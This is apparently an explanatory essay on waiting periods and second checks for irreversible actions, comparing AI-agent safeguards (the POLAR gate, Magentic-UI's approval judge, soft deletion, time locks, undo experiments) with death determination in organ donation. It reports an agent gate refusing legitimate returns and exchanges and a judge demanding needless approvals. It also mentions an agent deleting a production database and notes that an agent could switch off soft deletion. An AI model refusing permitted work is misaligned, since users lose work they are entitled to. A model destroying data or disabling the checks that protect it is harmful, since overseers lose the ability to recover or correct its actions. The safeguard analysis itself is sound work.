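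The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination. The scores below are average task rewards, where 1 means the agent completed every task correctly.

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, POLAR | Retail, no gate | Retail, POLAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
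| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.387 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.478 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

With POLAR, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, while the two stronger ones scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower, and the two strongest lost more than half their score. Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, POLAR improved scores in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type.

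The retail losses probably arose because POLAR refused legitimate customer requests. It most often refused returns and exchanges, which it treats as reaching outside the system. An action can be irreversible and still be what the user wants, so a gate that refuses all such actions will block correct work. POLAR can be set to ask the customer for consent instead, which suits a shop better, but the surviving records of that test conflict and the paper leaves out the results.

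The search for an inverse may contribute little to the airline gains. A further test with Qwen3 8B removed every kind of inverse except exact ones. The airline description contains no exact inverses, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The gain was still 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. A weak agent probably does better when it makes fewer changes, whatever the reason for blocking them. In addition, task reward measures whether the agent finished the job correctly, not whether the gate prevented an irreversible mistake.

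### Magentic-UI: a model for the doubtful cases

Both the registry and POLAR assume that a tool's name and inputs reveal roughly what it will do. A click in a web browser doesn't fit that assumption, because the same call can open a menu or buy a car. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that deals with this by sorting actions into three groups. Developers label each type of action in advance:

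- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page. It runs at once.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A second language model decides whether to ask the user.

The second model, which acts as a judge, sees the proposed action and the task history. Its instructions are to require approval if the action could have irreversible effects or be complicated to undo, or if it could affect safety, privacy, important data or other people. Submitting a form, sending an email or making a purchase needs approval, but typing a harmless search query does not. The judge must require approval when in doubt, and it may answer only yes or no.

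This arrangement uses fixed rules for the clear cases, because they are faster than the model and an attacker cannot change their outcome by persuasion. But the judge's standard is much broader than reversibility, so it can require approval for actions that are easy to undo. In a study with 12 users, six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which can be undone with a click. Users did want to approve payments, subscriptions and emails.

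Magentic-UI also resisted all 24 attacks in an internal safety test, but that result doesn't show how much the judge contributed. The agent worked in a sealed-off environment with a browser that held no passwords, so some attacks would have failed even if the user had approved them.

Yao and colleagues provide better evidence of how well models can sort actions this way. They had two language models decide whether each sampled tool was destructive, with a third to settle disagreements. Two people then independently labelled 60 of the tools. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In every disagreement about destructiveness, the models had flagged an action that the people considered reversible or harmless. Such errors are safer than the reverse, though they add needless stops. The models could read each tool's source code, whereas a judge in a browser sees only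 a button and what led up to it.

### Medicine knows its irreversible acts in advance

The irreversible acts that follow a declaration of death, such as organ removal, burial and cremation, make a short list that everyone in a hospital knows beforehand, so doctors do not need a classifier to identify them. Rule-makers can therefore attach a safeguard to a specific act, and doctors can concentrate on establishing whether the patient is dead. The German rules, for example, require a second examination before cremation.

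Software companies can do the same for operations they control. Railway delays the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, and it did not need a model or a scoring system to know that this operation was dangerous. But software usually offers more than one way to destroy the same thing. Railway's delay at first did not cover deletions that programs requested, and it still does not cover a command that empties the tables. A rule about cremation can be applied at the crematorium, because every cremation has to go through one. There is no such single place to stop an agent that can run arbitrary commands, so a check on those commands has to recognize a deletion in any form.

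## Why do doctors wait before declaring death, and how long?

Doctors usually have no need to declare death quickly after a patient's heart stops. Organ donation after circulatory death (DCD) is the exception. In these cases, the patient depends on a ventilator or drugs, doctors see no prospect of recovery, and the family agrees to withdraw life support. If the heart then stops soon enough, a member of the hospital's own team declares death and surgeons remove the organs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026), which sets US transplant policy, counted 943 such donors in 2010 and 7,283 in 2024, when they made up 43% of all deceased donors.

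After the last pulse, the teams wait a few minutes without touching the patient before they make the first incision. They wait to rule out autoresuscitation, in which a stopped heart starts again on its own.

### How often hearts restart

For a long time, little evidence supported any particular number of minutes. The review *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* could cite only two small studies of donors and dying patients. In one, none of 73 donors' hearts restarted during a five-minute wait. In the other, a pilot study, no heart restarted after more than 89 seconds.

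Dhanani and colleagues then ran a much larger study, *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (2021), in 20 intensive care units in Canada, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands. They screened 1,999 patients and included 631, all of whom were about to die after a planned withdrawal of life support, with no attempt at resuscitation. A catheter in an artery measured each patient's blood pressure continuously, and an electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded the heart's electrical activity. The researchers planned to keep recording for 30 minutes after the declaration of death.

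Bedside staff reported any return of activity they noticed. Later, at least two reviewers who did not know the patient's history examined the recordings. They counted a restart when the pulse pressure had been below 5 mm Hg for at least a minute and then rose above that level, with at least one electrical heartbeat. This threshold is low, since a healthy pulse pressure is around 40 mm Hg.

Among the 480 patients with complete recordings, 67 (14%) had hearts that restarted at least once, with 77 restarts in all. Fifty-five restarts came after one to two minutes without a pulse, and 22 came later, the last after 4 minutes 20 seconds. About half of the 67 patients had a restart that lasted a single beat. The median restart lasted 3.9 seconds, but one lasted more than 13 minutes. No patient whose heart restarted regained consciousness or survived.

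The longest gap in this group of patients was 4 minutes 20 seconds, almost three times the pilot study's 89 seconds. This figure is not a biological limit, because the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. A study of 5,000 patients might well find a longer gap.

### What the absence of later restarts can prove

For 432 patients the recording ran for the full 30 minutes, and none of their hearts restarted after more than five minutes without a pulse. A calculation called the rule of three can estimate how high the true rate of such restarts could still be.

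Let *p* be the true chance of a restart after five minutes. The chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce no restarts 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If no events occur in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on their probability is therefore about 3/*n*.

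With 432 patients, the upper bound on the chance of a late restart is 0.69%. Dhanani's team used a stricter 97.5% limit and got 0.85%, which they report as less than 1%. If US donors resemble the patients in the study, the 0.69% bound allows for late restarts in up to about 50 of the 7,283 donors in 2024, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, researchers would need 3,000 patients with no late restart. Even a single weak heartbeat counts as a restart, so the chance that a patient could recover is presumably much lower than the bound.

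The calculation is valid only if researchers choose the cut-off before they see the data. If they had looked at the data first and then picked 4 minutes 21 seconds, they would have been certain to find no later restarts. Five minutes meets this condition because most donation protocols already used it.

The new cases also have to resemble the old ones, and the evidence for that is weaker. Only 32 of the patients with usable recordings became donors, and monitoring of donors stopped after five minutes, as donation protocols require. The evidence about later restarts therefore comes almost entirely from people who did not donate.

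A five-minute wait that works after a planned withdrawal of life support may be too short after failed cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Autoresuscitation (Lazarus phenomenon) after termination of cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of reports from 1982 to 2018, describes 65 patients whose circulation returned after staff had stopped CPR and declared them dead. Eighteen recovered fully. The longest recorded gap in such cases is ten minutes. The review links these events partly to the resuscitation itself, for example to excessive ventilation or a temporary standstill of the heart after an electric shock.

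The *AST-ASTS Statement on DCD*, from the two main US transplant societies, overlooks this difference. It gives 4 minutes 20 seconds as the longest recorded autoresuscitation, without limiting the figure to patients who had life support withdrawn. It also says the five-minute wait confirms death "beyond doubt", but data from 432 patients cannot establish that.

### How five minutes became the US minimum

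Before the study, most protocols recommended waiting five minutes, but practice ranged from two minutes to ten. The longest waits were in some European countries, according to The Hospitalist. One Colorado hospital waited only 75 seconds before recovering hearts from infants. US policy required a "predetermined waiting period" but did not specify its length, so hospitals could agree on two minutes with organ procurement organizations (OPOs), the non-profits that arrange organ recovery in each region.

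In a November 2025 safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in DCD Protocols*, OPTN's president disclosed verified reports of autoresuscitation (circulation returning on its own) after a declaration of death, in the early stages of organ recovery. He called such events extremely rare and urged organ procurement organizations to reconsider any wait shorter than five minutes. If signs of life appeared after the incision, surgeons were to stop and return the patient to the hospital's care team. The notice does not give the waiting times in the reported cases, so readers cannot tell whether a five-minute wait would have prevented them.

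HRSA had already directed OPTN to strengthen protections for donors, including a way for anyone involved to call a pause. The first draft of the new policy still set no minimum wait, but OPTN asked the public whether it should. Commenters wanted a specific minimum, based on the risk of autoresuscitation, that nobody could shorten without justification. In August 2026 the OPTN board approved a minimum of five minutes between the end of circulation and the start of organ recovery.

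The briefing paper for the board gives little reasoning beyond the comments and the need to exclude autoresuscitation. The November notice gives more, citing Dhanani's study, professional recommendations and the five-minute wait that most OPOs already used. It also discusses the trade-off between the risk to the patient and damage to the organs.

That damage comes from warm ischaemia, the time organs spend at body temperature without enough oxygenated blood. Their cells keep using energy that the blood no longer replaces. AOPO (2025), the association of US OPOs, warns that warm ischaemia can make organs unusable. Some of the harm may occur before the wait begins, because blood pressure can fall while the patient is dying. In Dhanani's study, the median time from withdrawal of life support to death was an hour.

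OPTN concludes that five minutes gives the best balance. Extending the wait from two minutes to five would have covered all 22 of the later restarts in the study. A ten-minute wait would have covered no more, and would have added another five minutes of warm ischaemia for every donor. This is a strong argument against two minutes but a weaker one against ten, because rare late restarts remain possible and neither OPTN nor anyone else has estimated how much each extra minute damages the organs.

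The one exception is when doctors have already declared a donor brain dead and the family wants to stay until the heart stops. Surgeons then need not wait five minutes afterwards, because the declaration does not depend on the heart. The draft policy also required OPOs to report any autoresuscitation that occurs after the waiting period. If someone is still watching for a restart at that point, such reports could eventually show whether five minutes is long enough.

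### Waiting before a test for brain death

Doctors confirm circulatory death by watching for a pulse during the waiting period and finding none. For brain death, most of the waiting comes before the test, because a patient who is cold, sedated or recently injured can lack reflexes that will later return. An immediate examination could therefore give the wrong answer even if the doctor performed it perfectly.

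The current US guideline has a different requirement for each source of error (Guideline Central, *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, 2023).

| What could mislead the examiner | What doctors do before the examination |
| --- | --- |
| Brain injury from loss of oxygen, age two or older | Wait at least 24 hours after the injury |
| Any acute brain injury, under age two | Wait at least 48 hours after the injury |
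| Recent treatment for high pressure in the skull | Wait long enough to exclude recovery, judging by the injury and brain scans |
| Body temperature of 35.5°C or below | Rewarm to at least 36°C, then wait at least 24 hours |
| Sedating drugs whose blood level is unavailable | Wait at least five half-lives, or longer if the body may clear them slowly |
| Drugs that paralyse muscles | Test a nerve or tendon reflex to exclude their effect |

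A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. After five half-lives, about 3% of the drug remains. For a sedative with a half-life of 20 hours, that takes 100 hours, or just over four days. After a fixed wait of 24 hours, about 44% would remain. Kidney or liver disease, obesity and earlier hypothermia can slow clearance, so the guideline calls for a longer wait in those patients.

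If a laboratory can measure the drug, the examiner can use the result instead of counting half-lives. For pentobarbital, a strong sedative, the guideline requires a measured level below 5 micrograms per millilitre or below what the laboratory can detect. Waiting is a less certain substitute for measurement because patients clear drugs at different speeds.

Before evaluating a patient for brain death, doctors must identify what injured the brain and confirm that such an injury can cause brain death. If a patient is comatose, has no reflexes and doesn't breathe, but nobody knows why, the guideline requires doctors to look for the cause instead of starting the evaluation. Without knowing the cause, they can't know what might reverse or how long that would take. For example, the effects of an undetected poison could last longer than whatever waiting period they chose.

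The guideline requires clinicians to match the observation period to the injury ("must") but only recommends specific waits ("should"), such as 24 hours after a loss of oxygen. A clinician who waited exactly 24 hours in every case would therefore break the requirement.

### Permanent or irreversible?

The Uniform Determination of Death Act requires circulation to have stopped irreversibly, and the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network's policy still defines donation after circulatory death in the same terms. Strictly, "irreversibly" means that nothing could restart the circulation. Five minutes without a pulse supports only the weaker conclusion that the loss is permanent, meaning that the heart will not restart on its own and nobody will try to restart it.

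*The ethics of donation and transplantation*, a 2007 critique, uses survival after delayed CPR to show that circulation can sometimes be restored after several minutes without it. In a Spanish study of cardiac arrests, 61.1% of patients died before leaving hospital if CPR began after four to ten minutes, and 81% if it began after ten to twenty; the rest survived. Patients who have life support withdrawn are often much sicker, and few might survive delayed CPR. But doctors who declare death after five minutes cannot rely on the claim that resuscitation would be impossible.

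Doctors use the weaker standard for ordinary deaths too. *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* lists several conditions that justify it: autoresuscitation must no longer be possible, nobody may act to restore circulation, brain function must have ceased permanently, waiting longer must be able to confirm the death, and there must be social reasons to declare death early. These conditions are easy to accept on an ordinary ward, where nobody operates on the body and the loss becomes irreversible by any standard within hours. In organ donation, however, surgeons start operating during the period that would otherwise have confirmed the declaration.

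Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is even harder to reconcile with the condition about restoring circulation. Minutes after the declaration, surgeons connect the donor to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs again, either in the abdomen alone or in the chest as well. This limits the damage from warm ischaemia, so more organs survive. Before starting the pump, the surgeons block the vessels that lead to the head.

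In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that the procedure breaks the rule that donors must be dead before surgeons take their organs. Doctors declare the patient dead on the understanding that nobody will restart circulation, but the surgical team then restarts it. In her view, the donors are no longer dead when surgeons remove their organs.

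Defenders reply that NRP restores blood flow to organs and doesn't resuscitate a person. AST and ASTS consider it compatible with the rule if surgeons actively keep blood from the brain. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) stresses that the patient's treating team determines death before the procedure begins. HRSA's transplant director, Raymond Lynch, told NPR that NRP is safe when surgeons do it properly and could help with an organ shortage in which about 12 Americans die each day.

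The disagreement is about which loss makes the donor dead. NRP reverses the loss of circulation in the body as a whole. If death instead depends on the loss of circulation to the brain, the declaration can still stand during NRP, but only while the vessels to the head stay blocked. This brain-based definition is a more coherent defence of NRP, but it is not the one in the circulatory half of the Act. It also means that the five-minute wait no longer protects the donor by itself, because the wait gives evidence about whether a heart will restart unaided, not about whether a clamp will keep those vessels blocked once a pump is running.

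Clamps have failed to keep blood out. In November 2025, OPTN (2025) disclosed verified reports of unintended blood flow to the brain during NRP. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR that teams had seen "signs of life".

OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* responded with stricter advice. Surgeons should cut the vessels beyond the blockage and let them drain, so that any blood leaking past the blockage flows out instead of building up pressure towards the brain. They should not use paralysing drugs, which could hide the movement or breathing that would reveal a failure. If signs of life appear, the donor should go back to the care team at once.

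On 6 November 2026 the OPTN board approved the first phase of national rules for NRP, which take effect on 6 December and require surgeons to cut or vent the vessels as well as clamp them. Morgan thinks the rules add little, since most surgeons already do both. Morgan also objects that the board adopted them as an emergency measure before the public could comment. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp argues that the board should have settled the ethical questions first. OPTN has therefore accepted NRP with conditions but has not resolved what "irreversible" means. Its August policy on DCD left those questions to the separate NRP process, but it requires OPOs that expect to use NRP to tell families about it.

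### When a wait is informative

A waiting period can expose a mistaken judgement only if the mistake would produce a noticeable sign during the wait. Let *q* again be the chance that the judgement is wrong, and *s* the chance that the wait would expose the error. If the wait passes without a warning sign, the chance of error falls to *q*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *qs*).

Suppose one judgement in a hundred is wrong. If the wait exposes 90% of errors, a wait that reveals no error reduces the risk to about one in a thousand. If it exposes none, the risk is still one in a hundred, whether the wait lasts five minutes or a week.

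For autoresuscitation, *s* depends on whether the heart restarts during the wait and whether anyone notices. Dhanani's data are reassuring about the timing, because every recorded restart came within five minutes, but bedside staff identified only five of the 67 patients whose restarts appeared in the recordings. Many of the others had no more than a beat or two, and staff would be more likely to notice a lasting return. Still, if nobody had watched the arterial pressure during the wait, nearly all of the restarts would have gone unnoticed. Staff also reported restarts in eight patients that the recordings did not confirm, in two cases because the data were unavailable.

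Doctors must also monitor the pulse rather than the heart's electrical activity. In 7% of the 480 patients, the ECG showed electrical activity for more than 30 minutes after the last pulse, even though the heart was no longer moving blood. Some protocols recommend waiting for this activity to stop, which could add half an hour of warm ischaemia without making it any easier to detect a restart of the circulation. An arterial catheter measures the pulse directly, so five minutes of its readings can be more informative than half an hour of ECG.

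## When does a waiting period help with an agent's action?

During the five-minute wait after a patient's last pulse, a catheter in the artery will register a pulse if the heart restarts. A deleted database gives no comparable sign. The mistake is usually discovered when a person or program tries to use the data and cannot find it, which may take seconds or months. The right wait for an agent's action therefore depends on who uses the thing it changed, and how often.

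### Holding an action or keeping its effect cancellable

Some systems delay the whole action until the waiting period ends. Others carry out the visible part immediately and delay only the irreversible step.

Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the cancellation period the user chooses (Google, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). After that, the user cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Half a minute is enough for a sender who spots a wrong address just after clicking, but when an agent sends the message, there may be nobody at the screen to cancel it.

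Blockchain services use much longer holds, which they call time locks. Compound, a lending service run by programs on a blockchain, lets holders of its COMP tokens vote on changes for three days. A proposal that passes enters the time lock, and nobody can carry it out for another two days. OpenZeppelin, which publishes standard code for such services, describes the delay as a buffer. During it, users who disagree can leave the service or try to persuade the people with the power to cancel.

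Soft deletion follows the second design. The deleted item disappears from normal use, but the provider keeps it for a set time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a default of seven days for stored files, which customers can extend to 90. Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database, keeps deleted storage volumes for 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the system records when the deletion is due, emails the administrators and waits for a cancellation. It restores the volume if someone cancels and destroys the data otherwise. An error during the process cancels the scheduled deletion and triggers a report. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives one reason for extending the delay to requests from programs: an agent goes straight to its next tool call, without the hesitation a person would have before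 a bad command.

Encryption keys get some of the longest waits, because deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a wait of 7 to 30 days and uses 30 unless the customer chooses otherwise. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so a program that still needs it fails while an administrator can still cancel the deletion. Google's default is also 30 days. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key before scheduling its destruction, then watching the logs for programs that try to use it.

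Soft deletion, which makes the item unavailable at once, usually produces better evidence of a mistake than a hold does, because the missing item causes errors that people notice. During a hold nothing breaks, so somebody has to read the pending request and recognize the mistake. The errors caused by soft deletion do some harm, but the harm is limited if the owner can reverse the deletion. At PocketOS, an undo button would probably have turned a weekend without data into a much shorter outage.

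When an agent sends an email or pays a stranger, a waiting period can help only if it comes before the agent sends the message or money, because no part of the action can be postponed after it arrives.

### What has to happen during the wait

In either design, a wait can prevent a loss only if new information can arrive in time, someone or something looks for it, and the action can still be cancelled. Real systems have failed to meet each of these conditions.

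Some mistakes stay hidden throughout a waiting period, however long it is. AWS, for example, stores some encryption keys in pairs, with a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. After someone schedules a pair for deletion, anyone who has downloaded the public key can keep encrypting messages outside AWS without getting an error or notice. When the wait ends, AWS deletes the private key and nobody can decrypt those messages.

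Other information arrives on a fixed schedule. If a company uses a key only for a job that runs every three months, a 30-day wait starting at a random time would include the job about one time in three. Google Cloud advises keeping such a key disabled until the job has completed successfully, and adds that even careful checks cannot guarantee that nobody needs the key.

Even a long delay does not help if nobody knows about it. In early 2023, Google staff set up a private cloud, a reserved group of machines, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one field blank in an internal tool, so the system set a one-year term. In May 2024 the term ran out and the system deleted the private cloud. Google normally notifies customers before deletions they request, but nobody had requested this one, so Google sent no notice, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident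 impacting one of our customers* (2024). Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work and relied on backups in a separate storage service.

For encryption keys, the customer has to set up the monitoring. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to create an email alert that goes out when a program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. The email doesn't name the key, so the recipient has to find it in a log. AWS also offers a template that sends an alert as soon as anyone schedules a deletion. The template can also be set to cancel the deletion automatically, which blocks it instead of delaying it.

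Compound's users had the information and were paying attention, but could not easily cancel. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys proposed to move 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, from the treasury into an investment it controlled. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* records that the proposal passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. That day opponents submitted a second proposal, which would have given a community group control of the time lock and the power to cancel queued actions.

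The second proposal would have taken effect too late to stop the first. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* reports that voting on a new proposal starts about 44 hours after submission. With three days of voting and two days in the time lock, the rescue would have taken almost a week, while the first proposal had to wait only two days once it entered the lock. The Golden Boys gave up their proposal in exchange for a new investment product for token holders, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. The delay gave opponents enough time to bargain, but not enough to pass the second proposal if the group had refused.

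Cancellation can also fail if the agent removes the delay. Once a file is soft-deleted in Google's system, nobody can shorten the wait. But an administrator, or an agent with the same permissions, could turn soft deletion off beforehand and then delete files permanently. AWS's seven-day minimum wait for deleting keys is safer in this respect because customers cannot set it to zero.

### How long should the wait be?

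A simple model shows how the best length depends on discovery. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake (written *q* in the earlier formulas), *L* the loss if nobody cancels a mistaken action in time, and *k* the cost of each hour of waiting. Suppose that people discover a mistake at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that nobody has discovered it after *T* hours is then exp(−*rT*), and the expected cost of the whole arrangement is

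*C*(*T*) = *pL* · exp(−*rT*) + *kT*.

The first term is the remaining risk, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. The second is the cost of delay, which grows. Waiting slightly longer saves *pLr* · exp(−*rT*) per hour and costs *k* per hour. The saving declines over time, so the best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

*T* = ln(*pLr*/*k*) / *r*.

This applies only if *pLr* is greater than *k*. Otherwise, even the first hour of waiting does more harm than it prevents, so the best wait is zero.

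Suppose that one action in a hundred is a mistake, an uncorrected mistake costs $100,000, and each hour of delay costs $10. Without a wait, the expected loss is $1,000 per action. If people discover each mistake at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, so that discovery takes two hours on average, the wait with the lowest expected cost is ln(50)/0.5, or about 7.8 hours. People discover 98% of mistakes within that time. The expected cost falls to about $98 per action, of which $78 is for the delay and $20 is for mistakes still undiscovered.

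If almost no one is looking and *r* is 0.005 per hour, discovery takes 200 hours on average. The first hour of waiting then saves about $5 but costs $10, so the best wait is zero. A 48-hour hold would raise a company's expected cost from $1,000 to about $1,267.

Slower discovery calls for a longer wait only up to a point. With these figures, the best hold peaks at about 37 hours, when *r* is about 0.027 per hour, and shrinks to zero as *r* falls to 0.01. Below that rate, a company should get more people or programs to look for mistakes, or choose a design in which waiting does less harm.

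Soft deletion can make waiting much cheaper. Someone who was right to delete a database usually doesn't mind if the provider keeps a hidden copy, so the main cost is storage. At the price in Google Cloud's example, $0.02 per gigabyte per month, a 100-gigabyte database costs about $0.0027 an hour to keep. The table applies the formula to both designs, with *p* and *L* unchanged.

| Discovery rate *r* | Average time to discovery | Best hold (*k* = $10 an hour) | Best soft-deletion period (*k* = $0.0027 an hour) |
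| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 per hour | 2 hours | 7.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 0.05 per hour | 20 hours | 32 hours | 8 days |
| 0.005 per hour | 200 hours | None | 63 days |

In the last row, the same neglected database justifies either no hold or two months of soft deletion. This is a good reason to prefer soft deletion wherever it is possible.

Real discovery rates are hard to find, but *Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large systems, gives a rough figure. In the company's experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days. Even if "most" means 90%, the average discovery rate is only about 0.0016 per hour, too low for a hold to be worthwhile in the example above. Google lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common soft-deletion periods and sees little reason to go beyond 60.

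### What the model leaves out

Discovery rarely happens at a constant rate. Google notes that people are likely to notice quickly when a whole database is suddenly emptied, while a gradual loss may take days to reach the right person's attention. Problems that only the quarterly job exposes stay hidden for weeks, then all appear when it runs. Other regular checks also cluster discoveries around the times they run. Gmail runs programs, mostly daily, that look for inconsistencies in its stored data, and its developers count on them to expose the bugs behind those inconsistencies within 24 hours. With a daily check, a wait of slightly over a day catches nearly everything the check can detect, and a second day adds little.

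The formula also assumes that somebody will eventually find every mistake. The chance that the wait exposes an error, *s* in the earlier formula for a wait that reveals nothing, is now 1 − exp(−*rT*), which approaches 1 as *T* grows. The public-key case shows that some errors stay hidden however large *T* is, and for those errors the wait has drawbacks but no benefit.

A waiting period also has to leave enough time to recover after someone discovers the problem. Google Cloud restores about ten million soft-deleted files an hour, so a billion files take roughly four days. It therefore recommends more than the default seven days for very large collections. Under the default, a customer who needs four days to restore everything has only three days to notice the problem.

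Even with soft deletion, a delay can cause problems besides using storage. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user on the free plan had deleted a service and wanted to reinstall it. Railway refused the new volume because the old one still counted towards the user's storage limit, and the user asked whether anyone could force the deletion. Soft deletion also conflicts with privacy when a person has asked a company to erase their data. Google considers it impractical to retain deleted data for long behind the scenes in systems that must guarantee its destruction within a reasonable time.

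Finally, the model treats *p* as fixed. People might check an agent's work less carefully if they know they can undo it, which would raise *p*, though it is unclear by how much. A company will have to guess *p*, *L* and *r*, and the calculated hours are no more accurate than its guesses. Comparing *pLr* with *k* is still useful, because rough guesses are often enough to show that a hold is a waste of time.

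### Copies in place of waiting

A prior-state copy is a full record of what an action will change, saved before the action runs. It removes much of the need to wait, because the agent can act at once and somebody can restore the copy later. Unlike ordinary soft deletion, it also covers edits.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a service that the database-software company Prisma was planning in July. Before changing a database's structure, the service could test the change on a copy of the live database. It could also back up the real database and then make the change there. The test would reveal some errors in minutes that might otherwise surface days later. But a successful test would not show whether anyone still needs the data that the change removes.

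A copy is useful only if the mistake it is meant to correct doesn't destroy it or make it inaccessible. According to Abdelwahab, the request that deleted PocketOS's volume also made its backups look unavailable to the company. UniSuper's backups were in a separate service, which the deletion did not affect. Google warns against relying on replication, in which several machines hold the same data and update one another automatically. A mistaken deletion spreads to every replica, probably before anyone can isolate it. Making a separate copy takes time (40 minutes in Google's example of exporting a database snapshot), and the copy lacks anything entered after the latest snapshot.

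### When undoing a mistake causes another one

Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the five reversibility classes, also tested whether saved copies and undo commands restore what an agent has changed. In their file experiment, the agent edited a text file, and in some cases a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file, and all four gave the same result.

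| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further edits | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | Agent's edit disappears, colleague's work remains |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work disappears | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

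Of the three methods, only the obvious one, restoring the whole file, destroyed anything. When the other two could not undo the edit safely, they left the file alone, and a person would have to resolve the problem. If the system could not save a copy before the edit, it did not apply the agent's edit.

Git, the version-control program, stores changes as a sequence of commits, and a common way to undo a commit is to move back one step. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, moving back one step removed the colleague's commit from the sequence and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on disk. The researchers also found that undoing a commit made in the middle of a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. They labeled Git commits "restorable" with this exception.

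In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also erased the colleague's row. A test that only compared the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery. When the agent had changed an existing row, a more careful method worked better. It put the old value back only if the row still held the agent's value, so it restored the row when a colleague had changed a different one and did nothing when the colleague had changed the same one.

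The researchers also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor did not come back in any of the three. If the page had saved each keystroke in the browser's local storage, the whole draft came back in all three. Whether closing a tab destroys work therefore depends on how the page was built, which an agent may be unable to see.

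These experiments show that the failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery and used invented text on their own machines. The colleague's edit always came after the agent's, so the tests did not cover simultaneous changes.

The choice of waiting period also depends on what people may do during it. The longer people can undo an edit, the more work they may have built on it by the time they do. Soft deletion reduces this problem because nobody can edit the hidden item, though people may have created a replacement. With a hold, the item may change before the system acts on it. If an agent asks on Monday to delete a folder and the system deletes it on Wednesday, a colleague may have added files on Tuesday. The system should therefore check, just before deleting the folder, that the folder's contents haven't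 changed since the request.

Saved copies can replace more waiting and approval requests in some kinds of agent work than in others. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated saved copies in a replay of recorded agent runs, the copies removed only one of 1,904 approval requests in the runs without an attack. Most of the agents in those runs were handling airline bookings, shop orders and phone accounts, and the simulation covered only additions to private files.

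Holding an email for 30 seconds or two days before it is sent could prevent a disclosure to the wrong person, provided somebody checks the address during that time. Waiting helps here because a backup copy can't reverse a disclosure.

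## Does a second examination catch a mistaken declaration of death?

A waiting period exposes a mistake only if somebody looks for one. Many hospitals check a finding of brain death by having a doctor repeat the whole examination some hours later. A company that asks a second person or model to approve an agent's action hopes for similar protection. US hospitals long required a repeat examination for adults, but the national guideline now makes it optional. The evidence behind that choice covers some kinds of mistake much better than others.

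### The examination

The doctor first confirms that the patient is in a coma and doesn't respond to sight, sound, touch or pain. The doctor then tests the reflexes that run through the brain stem by shining a light into each pupil, touching the surface of each eye, turning the head, putting ice water into the ears and trying to provoke a gag and a cough. In brain death, none of this produces a response. Limb movements that come only from the spinal cord don't count as responses.

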